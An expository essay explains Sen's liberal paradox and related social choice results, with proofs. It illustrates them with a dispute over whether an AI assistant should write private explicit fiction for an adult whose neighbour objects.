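# Sen's Paretian liberal theorem and objections to other people's private AI use

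## Private requests, objections and the language of social choice

Social choice theory studies how the preferences of many people can combine into one collective decision, such as an election result, a law or a company's policy for its customers. Condorcet and Borda compared voting systems in eighteenth-century France, and in the mid-twentieth century the American economist Kenneth Arrow gave the field its modern form by asking which conditions a decision method could meet all at once. Amartya Sen asked a similar question in 1970 and proved that no method can always leave at least two people a private decision of their own and also follow every preference that all members of the society share. Economists call this result the liberal paradox, or the impossibility of a Paretian liberal. "Paretian" refers to Vilfredo Pareto, after whom the principle of following shared preferences is named.

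Suppose that Ana, an adult, asks an AI assistant to write a sexually explicit short story, which she will read at home and show to nobody. Her neighbour Ben knows that the assistant writes such stories for adults, and he would rather it refused these requests, including Ana's. He will never see the story, and the assistant's answer to her changes nothing in his own life. Ana is the requester and Ben the objector. Should Ben's preference count at all when a company or a legislature decides what the assistant may write for Ana? If Ana has the final say over her requests and Ben over his, can society still honour every preference they share?

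The case has a real counterpart. In October 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults, to "treat adult users like adults", as Fortune (2025) reported. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group in Washington, asked OpenAI to reverse the plan. NCOSE (2025) argued that sexualised chatbots harm their users' mental health and harvest their data. Altman replied to his critics that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that the plan ended in late March 2026 because investors were alarmed after xAI's chatbot Grok produced illegal sexual images of children, and because ChatGPT misjudged its users' ages more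 than 10% of the time. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), from September, describes the project as postponed without a date, not cancelled, but agrees that ChatGPT still restricts erotic requests.

Most of the recorded reasons in that dispute are about harm to minors or to the users themselves. Ben, by contrast, simply prefers that Ana not have the story. A preference about something that is another person's to decide is called a nosy preference. Whether real objectors hold many such preferences is an empirical question, but working out what would follow if they did requires a few terms from social choice theory.

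### States, rankings and rules

A social state is a complete description of a situation, including what each person does or receives. If everything else in Ana's and Ben's world stays fixed, social states differ only in whether Ana receives explicit fiction from an assistant and whether Ben does. If "on" means receiving it and "off" means not receiving it, then "Ana's assistant off, Ben's assistant on" is one of four social states. Each state is a list with one entry per user, so *n* users with two possibilities each give 2ⁿ states, or 1,024 for ten users. In general, if Xᵢ is the set of things that user *i* might receive, the set of social states is the product X₁ × X₂ × … × Xₙ.

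The entry records what Ana receives, and one company's policy does not determine that. Fortune noted that xAI was already offering sexually explicit chatbot companions when Altman made his announcement, so Ana's entry need not be "off" even if ChatGPT refuses her request.

An individual ranking is one person's ordering of all the social states from best to worst, with ties allowed. It must compare every pair of states and be transitive, so a person who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. A profile is a set of these rankings, one for each person. In one profile for the two neighbours, Ana cares only about her own entry, while Ben wants both entries off and minds his own more than hers.

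| Place | Ana's ranking | Ben's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Ana on, Ben off; Ana on, Ben on (tied) | Ana off, Ben off |
| 2nd | Ana off, Ben off; Ana off, Ben on (tied) | Ana on, Ben off |
| 3rd | | Ana off, Ben on |
| 4th | | Ana on, Ben on |

In this theory, a rule takes any profile and returns a social ranking of the states, and society then picks a state with no other state ranked above it. "Society" means whoever applies the rule, such as an electorate, a ministry or the policy team of an AI company. The best-known rule is pairwise majority voting, which compares states two at a time and ranks one above the other if more people prefer it. The definition also allows rules that few would defend, such as always copying Ana's ranking, whatever Ben thinks.

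The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives a way of counting the possible rules. Two people who each vote for one of two options can produce four profiles. For each profile, a rule may return either option or a tie. That makes 3⁴ = 81 possible rules for the smallest problem, and the number grows very quickly for larger ones. Theorists therefore seldom compare rules one by one. They write down conditions that a good rule should satisfy and ask which rules, if any, satisfy them all.

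Majority voting fails one such condition, as Condorcet discovered. Suppose that one person ranks x above y above z, another ranks y above z above x, and a third ranks z above x above y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. The social ranking is therefore circular, and every state loses to another. Sen's theorem also depends on a circular ranking, though not one produced by majority voting.

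An organisation can apply a rule for combining preferences without writing it down. AI companies train their assistants partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge which of several answers is better, the company fits a "reward model" that predicts those judgments, and training pushes the assistant toward answers that the reward model scores highly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if a company pools the ratings of an unrepresentative group of contractors, the assistant ends up optimising "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences". Because this process turns people's rankings into a policy, one can ask the same questions about it as about a voting system.

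### Unanimity

Under the weak Pareto principle, if every person strictly prefers state x to state y, society must rank x above y. In the profile above, Ana and Ben both prefer "Ana on, Ben off" to "Ana off, Ben on", Ana because she gets her story and Ben because he avoids one. Society must therefore rank "Ana on, Ben off" higher.

The strong Pareto principle covers more cases. It requires society to rank one state above another if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the reverse. If Ben prefers "Ana on, Ben off" to "Ana on, Ben on" and Ana is indifferent, the strong principle requires society to rank "Ana on, Ben off" higher. The weak principle does not, because Ana has no preference. Any rule that satisfies the strong principle also satisfies the weak one.

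Neither principle helps resolve the neighbours' dispute. Ana prefers "Ana on, Ben off" to "Ana off, Ben off", and Ben prefers the reverse, so they share no preference for society to follow.

The Pareto principle, on which unanimous preferences should be followed, is hard to argue with, and most economists do not dispute it. The usual exception is when people agree for incompatible reasons. Two men may each prefer a duel to no duel because each overrates his own chance of winning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as a case where one might set their agreement aside. But "a duel" is a gamble whose outcome is still open. The agreement disappears once the states are complete and specify which man dies. This is one reason to insist that a social state include everything relevant. Sen's objection to the Pareto principle is more interesting because it arises even when the states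 are complete.

### Walls, beds and the last word

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Sen began from a complaint about majority voting. He argued that if you prefer pink walls to white ones, society should let you have them, with everything else in the society unchanged, even if most of the community would like to see them white. Likewise, you should have absolute freedom to sleep on your back or your belly, even if a majority is "nosey enough" to feel that you must sleep on your back. Majority voting does not protect these choices, because it counts a neighbour's opinion of your bedroom exactly as it counts your own.

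The same arithmetic applies to Ana. Suppose a third neighbour, Carla, shares Ben's dislike, and the three vote between two states: one in which only Ana's entry is on, and one in which all three are off. Ana loses two to one. Everyone has voted honestly and followed the rules of majority voting, but Ana has lost control of what she reads at home because two other people object to it.

The argument depends on the words "given other things in the society". Sen compares two states that are alike in every respect except the colour of your walls. If painting them pink also turned your neighbour's house grey, the comparison would no longer be about your walls alone, and the case for letting you decide would be much weaker.

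A person's personal sphere consists of the features of a social state that are theirs to decide, such as the colour of their walls or the side they sleep on. If private requests belong there too, Ana's sphere includes her entry in the list and Ben's includes his. That is a moral claim and open to dispute. The list only lets us state it exactly: when two states differ only in Ana's entry, the choice between them is Ana's.

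Social choice theory expresses "the choice is Ana's" by saying that Ana is decisive. Person *i* is decisive over two states x and y if, whatever others prefer, society must rank x above y whenever *i* prefers x, and y above x whenever *i* prefers y. If Ana is decisive over "Ana on, Ben off" and "Ana off, Ben off", then society must rank the state with the story higher in the profile above, even though Ben prefers the other state and no matter how many people, Carla included, would agree with him. If Ana came to prefer no story, society would have to reverse its ranking.

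Being decisive gives a person strong power over a small set of choices. Sen required only that at least two people each be decisive over at least one pair of social states. A society that could not grant this would hardly count as liberal.

### One user's answer and everybody's default

A private answer fits the list because it can change while all the other entries stay the same. The assistant can write Ana's story and refuse Ben's request, or the other way round. Whichever answer Ben gets, there are two states that differ only in Ana's entry, and these are the pairs over which she could be decisive.

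The case is different when the company imposes one setting on all users. Suppose that the assistant must either write explicit fiction for everyone who asks or refuse everyone, and that everyone would ask and nobody has another source. Only two of the 2ⁿ lists are then available, "everybody on" and "everybody off". No two available states differ only in Ana's entry, so a right to choose between the two would also let her decide for Ben, Carla and everyone else in the neighbourhood.

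Actual assistants mix the two arrangements. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, describes a chain of command running from OpenAI through the developers who build on its models to individual users. Many of its guidelines are defaults, which developers and users can override. Others are platform-level rules, which neither can override, so users have no choice about what they cover. OpenAI gives the example of a request for help making a bomb, which would hit a hard safety boundary. To represent an overridable default, the list needs another entry at the front, a public one that belongs to nobody's personal sphere, as in "default off, Ana on, Ben off". Ana can still change her own entry, but a user who never changes the settings gets the default.

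On this description, the dispute over erotica on ChatGPT was about whether personal entries should exist. The adult mode would have let each verified adult decide, while NCOSE asked OpenAI to keep one answer for everyone. When OpenAI revised its Model Spec, Joanne Jang of its model behaviour team had already conceded, in remarks quoted by The Decoder, that no one set of behaviour standards could please everyone in the world.

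In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applied Sen's theorem to training on human ratings and concluded that a model trained democratically cannot respect the private preferences of more than one rater. Mishra defines a "protected domain" for each person, made up of pairs of alternatives that differ only in features private to that person. But the alternatives in Mishra's main example are three answers that one shared model might give about whether a political party is fascist, namely that it is, that it is not, or that its agenda is complicated and fits neither label. When the model moves from "complicated" to "not fascist", it does so for every user, so the difference is private to nobody. If the company let each of two users have their own answer, there would be 3 × 3 = 9 states instead of three, and some pairs of states would differ only in the answer one user gets. Mishra's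 practical recommendation, a family of models that each serve a narrower group, is a partial step toward such separate answers.

The example also does not produce the inconsistency that Mishra reports. One rater ranks the answers "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the other ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Individual rights, as Mishra applies them, put "complicated" above "fascist" and "not fascist" above "complicated". The raters share only a preference for "complicated" over "fascist". A social ranking of "not fascist", then "complicated", then "fascist" satisfies all these conditions. The theorem still holds, but it needs a profile in which the two people's shared preferences conflict with what each has the right to decide, and these two rankings do not provide one.

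## Sen's theorem and its proof

In a 1970 article in the *Journal of Political Economy* (volume 78, pages 152–157), Sen proved that whenever two people each have the final say on something, some combination of individual preferences will make their decisions conflict with a preference that everyone shares. He illustrated this with a quarrel over a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel.

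### One book and two readers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the two men in the example Prude and Lewd. With only one copy of the book, there are three possible states: Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Prude thinks the book is indecent and would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would rather read the book than have nobody read it, but he would most like Prude to read it.

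| Place | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Nobody reads | Prude reads |
| 2nd | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| 3rd | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

Society has to compare the states two at a time.

1. "Nobody reads" and "Prude reads" differ only in what Prude reads, so the choice is Prude's. He prefers that nobody read the book, and society must rank "nobody reads" above "Prude reads".
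2. "Lewd reads" and "nobody reads" differ only in what Lewd reads, so the choice is Lewd's. He wants the book, and society must rank "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads".
3. "Prude reads" and "Lewd reads" differ in what both men read, so neither man is decisive. But both prefer "Prude reads", and the weak Pareto principle requires society to rank it above "Lewd reads".

Every state now loses to another. The rights outcome is the state that results when each person decides their own personal sphere. Here it is "Lewd reads", since Prude would decline the book and Lewd would pick it up. But both men prefer "Prude reads" to this outcome. Giving Prude the book would force it on a man who would rather leave it unread, and throwing it away would overrule Lewd about his own reading.

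One may find Prude meddlesome and Lewd spiteful, but each has a complete and transitive ranking. They agree on "Prude reads" for different reasons, but unlike the two duellists, they know exactly what the outcome will be.

### What the theorem assumes

Write x ≻ᵢ y when person *i* strictly prefers x to y, x ≻ y when society ranks x strictly above y, and x ≽ y when society ranks x at least as high as y. Sen imposed three conditions on the rule that turns a profile into a social ranking:

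- **U (unrestricted domain).** The rule gives a social ranking for every logically possible profile of complete and transitive individual rankings.
- **P (weak Pareto principle).** For any states x and y, if x ≻ᵢ y for every person *i*, then x ≻ y.
- **L\* (minimal liberalism).** There are at least two different people, *i* and *j*, a pair of distinct states {x, y} over which *i* is decisive, and a pair of distinct states {z, w} over which *j* is decisive.

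Condition U requires a rule to work for every profile of individual preferences, so a single profile on which it fails is enough to refute it. The theorem therefore shows that every rule that meets the other conditions produces a circular ranking for some profile, though a given society may never have those preferences.

Sen also stated a stronger condition, L, which makes every person decisive over some pair of alternatives. L\* requires this for only two people, so an impossibility for L\* also holds for L. Requiring it for only one person would not produce an impossibility, because a rule that always copies Ana's ranking satisfies U and P and makes her decisive over every pair. L\* excludes that rule because Ana's ranking prevails whenever she and Ben disagree, so Ben is not decisive over any pair.

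L\* is otherwise a weak condition. Ana's half of it is met if she is decisive over her own entry when Ben's is off, even if she has no say when his is on. The choice doesn't have to concern private life either. Making Ana decisive between two candidates for mayor would satisfy her half as well as letting her choose her own reading. Sen motivated L\* with examples about walls and beds, but the proof works for any two pairs of states.

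The last assumption is about the social ranking, which Arrow had required to be complete and transitive, like an individual's. Sen required only that society always be able to choose, meaning that every nonempty finite set of states has at least one best state. A state x is best in a set S if x ≽ y for every y in S. Sen's requirement is met exactly when the social ranking is complete, ranks each state at least as high as itself, and contains no circle x₁ ≻ x₂ ≻ … ≻ xₖ ≻ x₁.

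Suppose society ranks x above y and y above z, but is indifferent between x and z. A transitive ranking would put x above z, so this one fails Arrow's requirement. It still meets Sen's, because x is at least as good as both y and z and society can choose it. Sen called a rule whose rankings always meet his requirement a social decision function. His theorem says that **no social decision function satisfies U, P and L\***.

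### The proof in three cases

Let person 1 be decisive over x and y, and person 2 over z and w. The two pairs can share both states, one state, or none. In each case it is enough to find one profile that leaves society without a best state, because Condition U requires the rule to handle that profile.

Suppose that the two pairs are the same, so that z is y and w is x. Let the rankings be:

- Person 1: x, then y
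- Person 2: y, then x

Suppose both people are decisive over the pair x and y, and person 1 prefers x to y while person 2 prefers y to x. Then person 1's decisiveness gives x ≻ y and person 2's gives y ≻ x, which is a contradiction. So two people cannot both be decisive over the same pair, and proving this does not require the Pareto principle.

Now suppose that the pairs share one state, so that w is x. Person 1 is decisive over x and y, and person 2 over z and x. Let the rankings be:

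- Person 1: x, then y, then z
- Person 2: y, then z, then x

Person 1 is decisive between x and y and prefers x, so x ≻ y. Everyone prefers y to z, so y ≻ z by the Pareto principle. Person 2 is decisive between z and x and prefers z, so z ≻ x. The social ranking is therefore a cycle, x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x, and the set {x, y, z} has no best state. In Sen's example of the book, Prude is person 1 and Lewd is person 2, x is "nobody reads", y is "Prude reads" and z is "Lewd reads".

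Finally, suppose that all four states are distinct. Let the rankings be:

- Person 1: w, then x, then y, then z
- Person 2: y, then z, then w, then x

Person 1 prefers x to y, so x ≻ y. Person 2 prefers z to w, so z ≻ w. Both people prefer y to z and w to x, so the Pareto principle gives y ≻ z and w ≻ x. The social ranking is x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ w ≻ x, so the set {x, y, z, w} has no best state.

If the society has more than two members, the proof still works when the others share person 1's ranking. They then have every preference that the proof needs to be unanimous, and their opinions on the remaining pairs make no difference. Having more states to choose from does not guarantee a best one. If everybody ranks the additional states below those in the circle, the Pareto principle requires society to do the same, and still no state in the circle is best.

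The proof uses each right in only one direction: society must rank x above y if person 1 does, and z above w if person 2 does. Sen therefore stated the theorem in a stronger form with one-way rights, provided that x and z are different states and so are y and w. In the story of the book, Prude's right to refuse it and Lewd's right to read it are enough for the proof.

The proviso is there because two rights that favour the same state cannot both be part of a circle. A circle passes through each state once, so it could use only one of the two rights. All its other links would be unanimous preferences, which the holder of that right shares, so the holder's own ranking would have to be circular. For the same reason, the theorem does not hold if only one person has rights. When two people have rights, each person's preferences can supply part of the circle without either person's own ranking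 being circular.

Early critics disputed whether L\* should be called liberalism, but Sen noted in his 1971 reply that they did not question the theorem's validity.

### How orderly people produce a circular ranking

The proof shows that the circle exists but doesn't fully explain how people with consistent preferences produce it. Saari and Petron (2006), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, describe a method for constructing every such example, and it works well on the story of the book.

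Sen's example can be built from two people, Prude and Lewd, who have the same circular preferences. Each prefers "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", "Lewd reads" to "nobody reads", and "nobody reads" to "Prude reads". Since they agree on every pair, the Pareto principle makes society's ranking circular too. Now suppose each man is decisive over his own reading. Society's ranking of "Lewd reads" and "nobody reads" then depends on Lewd alone, so reversing Prude's opinion on that pair doesn't change it. Prude's ranking becomes "nobody reads", "Prude reads", "Lewd reads", which is transitive. Reversing Lewd's opinion about Prude's reading also leaves society's ranking unchanged, and Lewd's ranking becomes "Prude reads", "Lewd reads", "nobody reads". These are the two men's rankings in Sen's example, and society's ranking is still circular.

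Saari had proved in 2001 that every example of the theorem that relies on decisive people and unanimous preferences arises this way. He and Petron conclude that minimal liberalism in effect cancels the assumption that individuals are rational. The social ranking is the same for rational people as it would be for people with circular preferences, so a circular result is to be expected.

This is mathematically illuminating, but it is less clear whether it counts against L\*. The information that drops out is Prude's opinion of what Lewd reads and Lewd's opinion of what Prude reads, and a defender of personal rights will say that society should disregard those opinions. The trouble comes when the Pareto principle reintroduces them through the comparison of "Prude reads" with "Lewd reads".

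### Why Arrow's exits do not help

Arrow's theorem says that if there are at least three states, no rule satisfies five conditions together. The first two are U and P. The third is that the social ranking must be complete and transitive. The fourth is that there must be no dictator, meaning nobody whose strict preferences society always follows. The fifth, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that society's ranking of two states depends only on how individuals rank those two. Economists have mostly tried to avoid Arrow's result by relaxing either transitivity or independence. Relaxing either one does avoid it, and Prude and Lewd can show what happens in each case.

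Under what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Pareto extension procedure, society ranks x at least as high as y unless everyone prefers y to x. For the two readers, it puts "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads" and ties each of them with "nobody reads". That ranking is not transitive, but it has two best states, "Prude reads" and "nobody reads", and the procedure meets all of Arrow's other conditions. But it also lets any one person prevent society from ranking a state above another that this person prefers. Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that some group of people must hold such vetoes under any rule that keeps Arrow's other conditions and lets only the ties be intransitive.

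The procedure avoids a circle by giving up L\*. Lewd prefers reading the book to leaving it unread, but society ranks the two as equally good. Society disregards Prude's preference about his own reading in the same way.

The Borda count drops independence instead. Each person gives three points to their favourite of the three states, two to the next and one to the last. "Prude reads" gets five points, two from Prude and three from Lewd. "Nobody reads" gets four and "Lewd reads" gets three. This ranking is complete and transitive, but it conflicts with both men's preferences about their own reading. It places "Prude reads" above "Nobody reads", though Prude would rather not read the book, and "Nobody reads" above "Lewd reads", though Lewd would rather read it.

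Sen's theorem can't be avoided by giving up transitivity or independence of irrelevant alternatives, because it assumes neither. Instead of a transitive social ranking, it requires only a best state in every set, and each case of the proof ends with a set that has none. Independence restricts how the social ranking of two states may change when people's opinions of other states change, so an argument that uses it has to compare several profiles, whereas each case of Sen's proof uses only one.

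Sen did not prove Arrow's theorem from weaker assumptions. Decisiveness includes some independence, because society's ranking of Ana's pair depends only on her own ranking of it. L\* is also stronger than the absence of a dictator. Majority voting has no dictator, but it gives Ana no protected choice. Someone who drops L\* avoids Sen's theorem but still faces Arrow's.

There is one more way to relax the output, and Sen considered it too. Perhaps society does not need a ranking. It could have a choice function, a list that says directly what to pick from each set of options, even if no ranking would produce those picks. For the two readers, society might pick as follows:

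| Options available | Society picks |
|---|---|
| Prude reads, Lewd reads | Prude reads |
| Lewd reads, nobody reads | Lewd reads |
| Prude reads, nobody reads | Nobody reads |
| All three | Prude reads |

Each choice from a pair respects the Pareto principle or the right of the man concerned, and an option is also chosen when all three are available. But that option is Prude reading the book, even though leaving it unread was also available and the decision between those two was supposed to be his. The list satisfies P and L\* only because both conditions, as stated, concern pairs.

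Sen answered by restating the two conditions for larger sets. If everyone prefers x to y, society must not pick y from any set that also contains x. If Ana is decisive over x and y and prefers x, society must not pick y while x is available. Society then may not pick "Prude reads" because "nobody reads" is available, may not pick "nobody reads" because "Lewd reads" is available, and may not pick "Lewd reads" because both men prefer "Prude reads". No option remains, so the impossibility holds even without a social ranking. One could object that a right over a pair need not bind society when a third option is open, but then Prude would lose his right to refuse the book as soon as somebody else wanted to read it.

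### Sen's two conclusions

One of the two conclusions Sen drew in 1970 was that the ultimate guarantee of individual liberty may lie less in rules than in "developing individual values" that respect other people's personal choices. The circle appears only under particular combinations of preferences. If Prude did not care what Lewd reads, he would rank "Lewd reads" level with "nobody reads" and above "Prude reads". The two men would no longer both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", and Lewd could have the book without violating the Pareto principle.

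Saari and Petron give this suggestion some mathematical support. They say that a decisive person's choice between two states imposes a "strong negative externality" on anyone who ranks those states in the opposite order, with at least one other state in between. Lewd's decision to read does this to Prude, who ranks "Prude reads" between the two states, and Prude's refusal does it to Lewd. Saari and Petron prove that in every circle of Sen's kind, every member of the society suffers at least one such externality. The circle therefore cannot arise in a population whose members never object strongly, in this sense, to one another's protected choices.

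"Strongly" here means only a gap in a ranking, which does not measure how much anyone suffers and can change when someone adds another state to the list. Saari and Petron also propose a rule based on this result, under which a person is decisive only when nobody else strongly opposes the choice. In Sen's example both men would lose their rights, since each strongly opposes the other's choice. This would avoid the circle, but nothing would protect Prude from having to read the book. I find Sen's version more attractive because it asks people to restrain their own objections instead of letting those objections cancel other people's rights, but a legislature cannot enact it.

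Sen also argued that in societies whose members do not show that restraint, someone with liberal values may have to give up the Pareto principle, because the principle can have "deeply illiberal" consequences. This is surprising because following a unanimous preference seems to overrule nobody. With a single pair of states, this is true. If everyone prefers x to y, so does the person who is decisive over that pair, and the right and the principle agree. The conflict needs at least three states, because it arises when society combines a unanimous preference about one pair with individual decisions about others.

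For Prude and Lewd, giving up the Pareto principle means letting Lewd read the book even though both men would rather Prude read it. Sen later proposed restricting the principle instead of abandoning it, and Gibbard argued in 1974 that the two men might do better to waive their rights. Sen's 1970 article shows only that a society that keeps U and P, and requires a best state in every set of options, cannot guarantee even two people the final decision about what they read.

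## When private AI use produces the conflict and when it does not

Under Sen's theorem, minimal liberalism conflicts with the Pareto principle for some combination of preferences, but two particular neighbours may not have those preferences. As first described, Ana cared only about her own assistant, while Ben wanted both assistants off and minded his own more than hers. If each of them decides about their own assistant, Ana gets her story and Ben gets none. Ben dislikes this result, but no other state suits Ana better, so there is none that both would prefer, and the two principles do not conflict.

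### Two neighbours who would both rather swap

Suppose now that Ana dislikes explicit fiction and Ben enjoys it. In the state (off, on), Ben receives it from his assistant and Ana does not. Ana would most like neither of them to receive it. But if one of them must, she would rather it were her, because she so dislikes the thought of Ben enjoying it. Ben would most like both of them to receive it. He thinks Ana is a prig, and if only one of them can receive it, he too would rather it were Ana.

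| Place | Ana's ranking | Ben's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | (off, off) | (on, on) |
| 2nd | (on, off) | (on, off) |
| 3rd | (off, on) | (off, on) |
| 4th | (on, on) | (off, off) |

Ana prefers her own assistant off whatever Ben does, and Ben prefers his on whatever Ana does. The rights outcome is therefore (off, on), which both rank third. Both rank (on, off) second, so they would both be happier if they changed places. Minimal liberalism and the weak Pareto principle settle five comparisons:

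| Higher state | Lower state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (off, off) | (on, off) | Ana decides her own entry |
| (off, on) | (on, on) | Ana decides her own entry |
| (off, on) | (off, off) | Ben decides his own entry |
| (on, on) | (on, off) | Ben decides his own entry |
| (on, off) | (off, on) | Both prefer it |

Each of the four states ranks below another, so society has no best state to pick. The rankings form two cycles. One is (on, off) ≻ (off, on) ≻ (off, off) ≻ (on, off), and the other has (on, on) in place of (off, off).

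Sen's story has only one copy of the book, but the conflict does not depend on that scarcity. An assistant can write for both neighbours at once, which adds a fourth state, and the conflict still arises.

Economists call a state efficient if no other state is better for someone and worse for nobody. Of the four states here, only the one the neighbours reach by deciding for themselves is inefficient. The other three are efficient because moving away from (off, off) would hurt Ana, moving away from (on, on) would hurt Ben, and any move away from (on, off) would hurt one of them.

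This is the structure of the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two prisoners each get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get longer sentences if both confess than if both keep quiet. Saari and Petron credit the comparison with Sen's example to a 1975 article by the economist Fine. In their own version of the game, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does, while a player who defects alone gets 6 and leaves the other with −1. Ana and Ben rank their four states in this order if "cooperating" means that Ana turns her assistant on and Ben turns his off. But a prisoner's confession lengthens the other's sentence, whereas Ben's story changes nothing in Ana's life except that she knows about it and minds. The comparison also suggests that Ana and Ben could strike a bargain, which raises its own difficulties.

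### How much nosiness the conflict needs

If Ben cares only about his own assistant, the conflict disappears, even though Ana's preferences stay the same and she objects to Ben's reading as much as before. Ben now ranks (off, on) and (on, on) tied for first, and (off, off) and (on, off) tied for last. The rights outcome is still (off, on), but Ben now prefers it to (on, off), so he and Ana no longer share any preference that conflicts with their rights. Society can rank (off, on) first, (off, off) and (on, on) tied for second, and (on, off) last. That ranking respects both people's decisions and violates no unanimous preference.

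In most disputes over private AI use, the objector probably cares about what strangers receive, while the person who asks for, say, an explicit story wants the story and has no wish to see it sent to people who hate the idea. Such a dispute may be bitter, but it is not an instance of Sen's theorem.

The conflict in the original example depends on how strongly each person cares about the other's AI use. At the rights outcome, (off, on), changing only Ana's entry makes Ana worse off, and changing only Ben's makes Ben worse off. A state that both prefer must therefore change both entries, and each person must care enough about the other's entry to accept the one they don't want for themselves. Julian Blau, an American mathematician who studied Sen's result in 1975, called people with such preferences meddlesome. He found that with two people, the conflict arises only if both are meddlesome.

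Blau also counted how often this happens. There are 75 ways to rank four states if ties are allowed, so two people have 75² = 5,625 possible profiles. Only four of them produce a conflict, as Dougherty and Edward report in *The Probability of Sen's Liberal Paradox*. The last case of Sen's proof, in which each person is decisive over one pair and the pairs share no state, gives the same number. Once we know which state each person prefers in their own pair, the circle fixes both rankings completely. Each person can prefer either state, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 profiles.

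Ana and Ben are each decisive over two pairs, so circles can arise in more ways. Ignoring ties, each can rank the four states in 24 ways, which gives 576 profiles. In 144 of these, each person wants the same thing from their own assistant whatever the other receives, and again only four of the 144 produce a circle. One is Ana and Ben's profile. The other three come from swapping "on" and "off" for Ana, for Ben, or for both.

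One of these variants may be the most likely to arise with AI systems. Two acquaintances have opposite politics, and each can set an assistant to argue their own side or to give balanced answers. Each would like partisan answers for themselves but would gladly give them up if the other had to hear a balanced account. Both choose partisan answers, though both would prefer that they both got balanced ones. If they are worried about how the other will vote, their preference is no longer only about a private answer. Both requesters are nosy here, unlike Ana in the first section.

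Of the remaining 432 profiles, 120 also produce a circle. In these, at least one person's wish for their own assistant depends on the other's setting. Suppose Ana wants the same setting as Ben, and Ben wants the opposite of Ana's. If both are on, Ben switches off, Ana follows him, Ben switches on again, and Ana follows. Individual rights alone then make society's ranking run in a circle through all four states, without any unanimous preference. Saari and Petron give a game of this form. It suits fashions better than private stories, since each person has to know the other's setting and want to react to it.

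### One person who minds their own business

With more people, suppose each user is decisive only over pairs of states that differ in that user's entry alone. If Carla, the third neighbour, now cares only about her own entry, no cycle can contain a step that comes from the weak Pareto principle, however nosy the others are.

To see why, follow any circle upwards, from each state to the one that society ranks above it, and watch what happens to Carla.

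- If another user's right puts the higher state above the lower one, the two states differ only in that user's entry, so Carla is indifferent between them.
- If Carla's own right does so, she prefers the higher state.
- If the weak Pareto principle does so, everyone strictly prefers the higher state, and that includes Carla.

No step makes Carla worse off, and a weak Pareto step makes her strictly better off. But the circle ends where it began, so she would have to prefer a state to itself.

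This derivation applies a more general result. In *Sen cycles and externalities*, Piggins and Salerno (2016) proved that in every circle combining the weak Pareto principle with decisive choices, each member of society opposes at least one of those choices. A member opposes a choice when somebody's right ranks one state above another and the member prefers the lower one. Carla never opposes anybody's choice, so a society that includes her cannot have such a circle. For circles of three states, Piggins and Salerno cite earlier work by Bernholz (1982) and Campbell and Kelly (1997).

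Piggins and Salerno show that Saari and Petron's theorem, that every member strongly opposes some choice in a circle, is not true of everybody. If it were, it would also rule out a circle in Carla's case. The theorem holds for people who are decisive somewhere in the circle and have no ties in their rankings. Carla's ranking is mostly ties because she is indifferent between states that give her the same entry. Even without ties, the theorem can fail for a bystander. In the book example, a third person who ranks "Prude reads" first, "nobody reads" second and "Lewd reads" last opposes both men's choices, but neither strongly.

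The correction also matters for Saari and Petron's remedy, which is to withdraw any right whose use somebody strongly opposes. Piggins and Salerno construct a society of four people and five states, with some ties, in which the circle appears even though nobody strongly opposes anything. The remedy would therefore leave every right in place, and that society would still have no best state.

Even when Carla is indifferent, Ana's and Ben's rights produce a circle if Ana wants to copy Ben and Ben wants to differ from Ana. Carla has no influence on this circle because her entry never changes. But if there are only two people and one is like Carla, no circle can form. Her right cannot appear in one, for the reason just given, and the other person's choices cannot form a circle by themselves.

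Other conditions on preferences allow people some nosiness. Dougherty and Edward (2022), in *The effect of unconditional preferences on Sen's paradox*, consider people whose preferences about their own private features do not depend on anything else. In Sen's story, Prude would then prefer both states in which he does not read the book to the one in which he does. He could still have opinions about Lewd's reading, but they would never lead him to agree to read the book. If everybody is like this, there are no circles, with or without the Pareto principle. A weaker condition is that each person always wants the same thing for themselves, other things being equal. Ana and Ben meet this condition and still end up in a circle. *The effect of unconditional preferences* finds that this sort of weaker condition excludes only the circles that arise from rights alone. *On the possibility of Paretian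 liberalism* (2023) connects the stronger condition with a similar property from 1981, "self-supporting preferences".

### Strong Pareto and the indifferent bystander

If Carla is indifferent, the conflict between Ana and Ben disappears under the weak Pareto principle, which applies only when everyone strictly prefers one option to another. The conflict can return under the strong principle, which allows some people to be indifferent.

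Ana and Ben again have their rankings from the first table, so both prefer (on, off) to (off, on). Carla likes explicit fiction and has her own assistant on, so the rights outcome for the three is (off, on, on). Ana and Ben both prefer (on, off, on) to this outcome, and Carla is indifferent between the two. Because of her indifference, the weak principle does not apply, and society can treat the rights outcome as best. The strong principle requires society to rank (on, off, on) above (off, on, on), since two people prefer it and nobody prefers the reverse. Ben's right puts (off, on, on) above (off, off, on), and Ana's puts (off, off, on) above (on, off, on). These rankings again form a cycle, and adding a million more people like Carla would not break it.

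The implications of Sen's theorem for a large society depend a good deal on which Pareto principle one accepts. I think the strong one is the better test, because the relation between Ana and Ben doesn't change when an indifferent third person moves in next door. It would be strange if their shared preference lost its force because of her.

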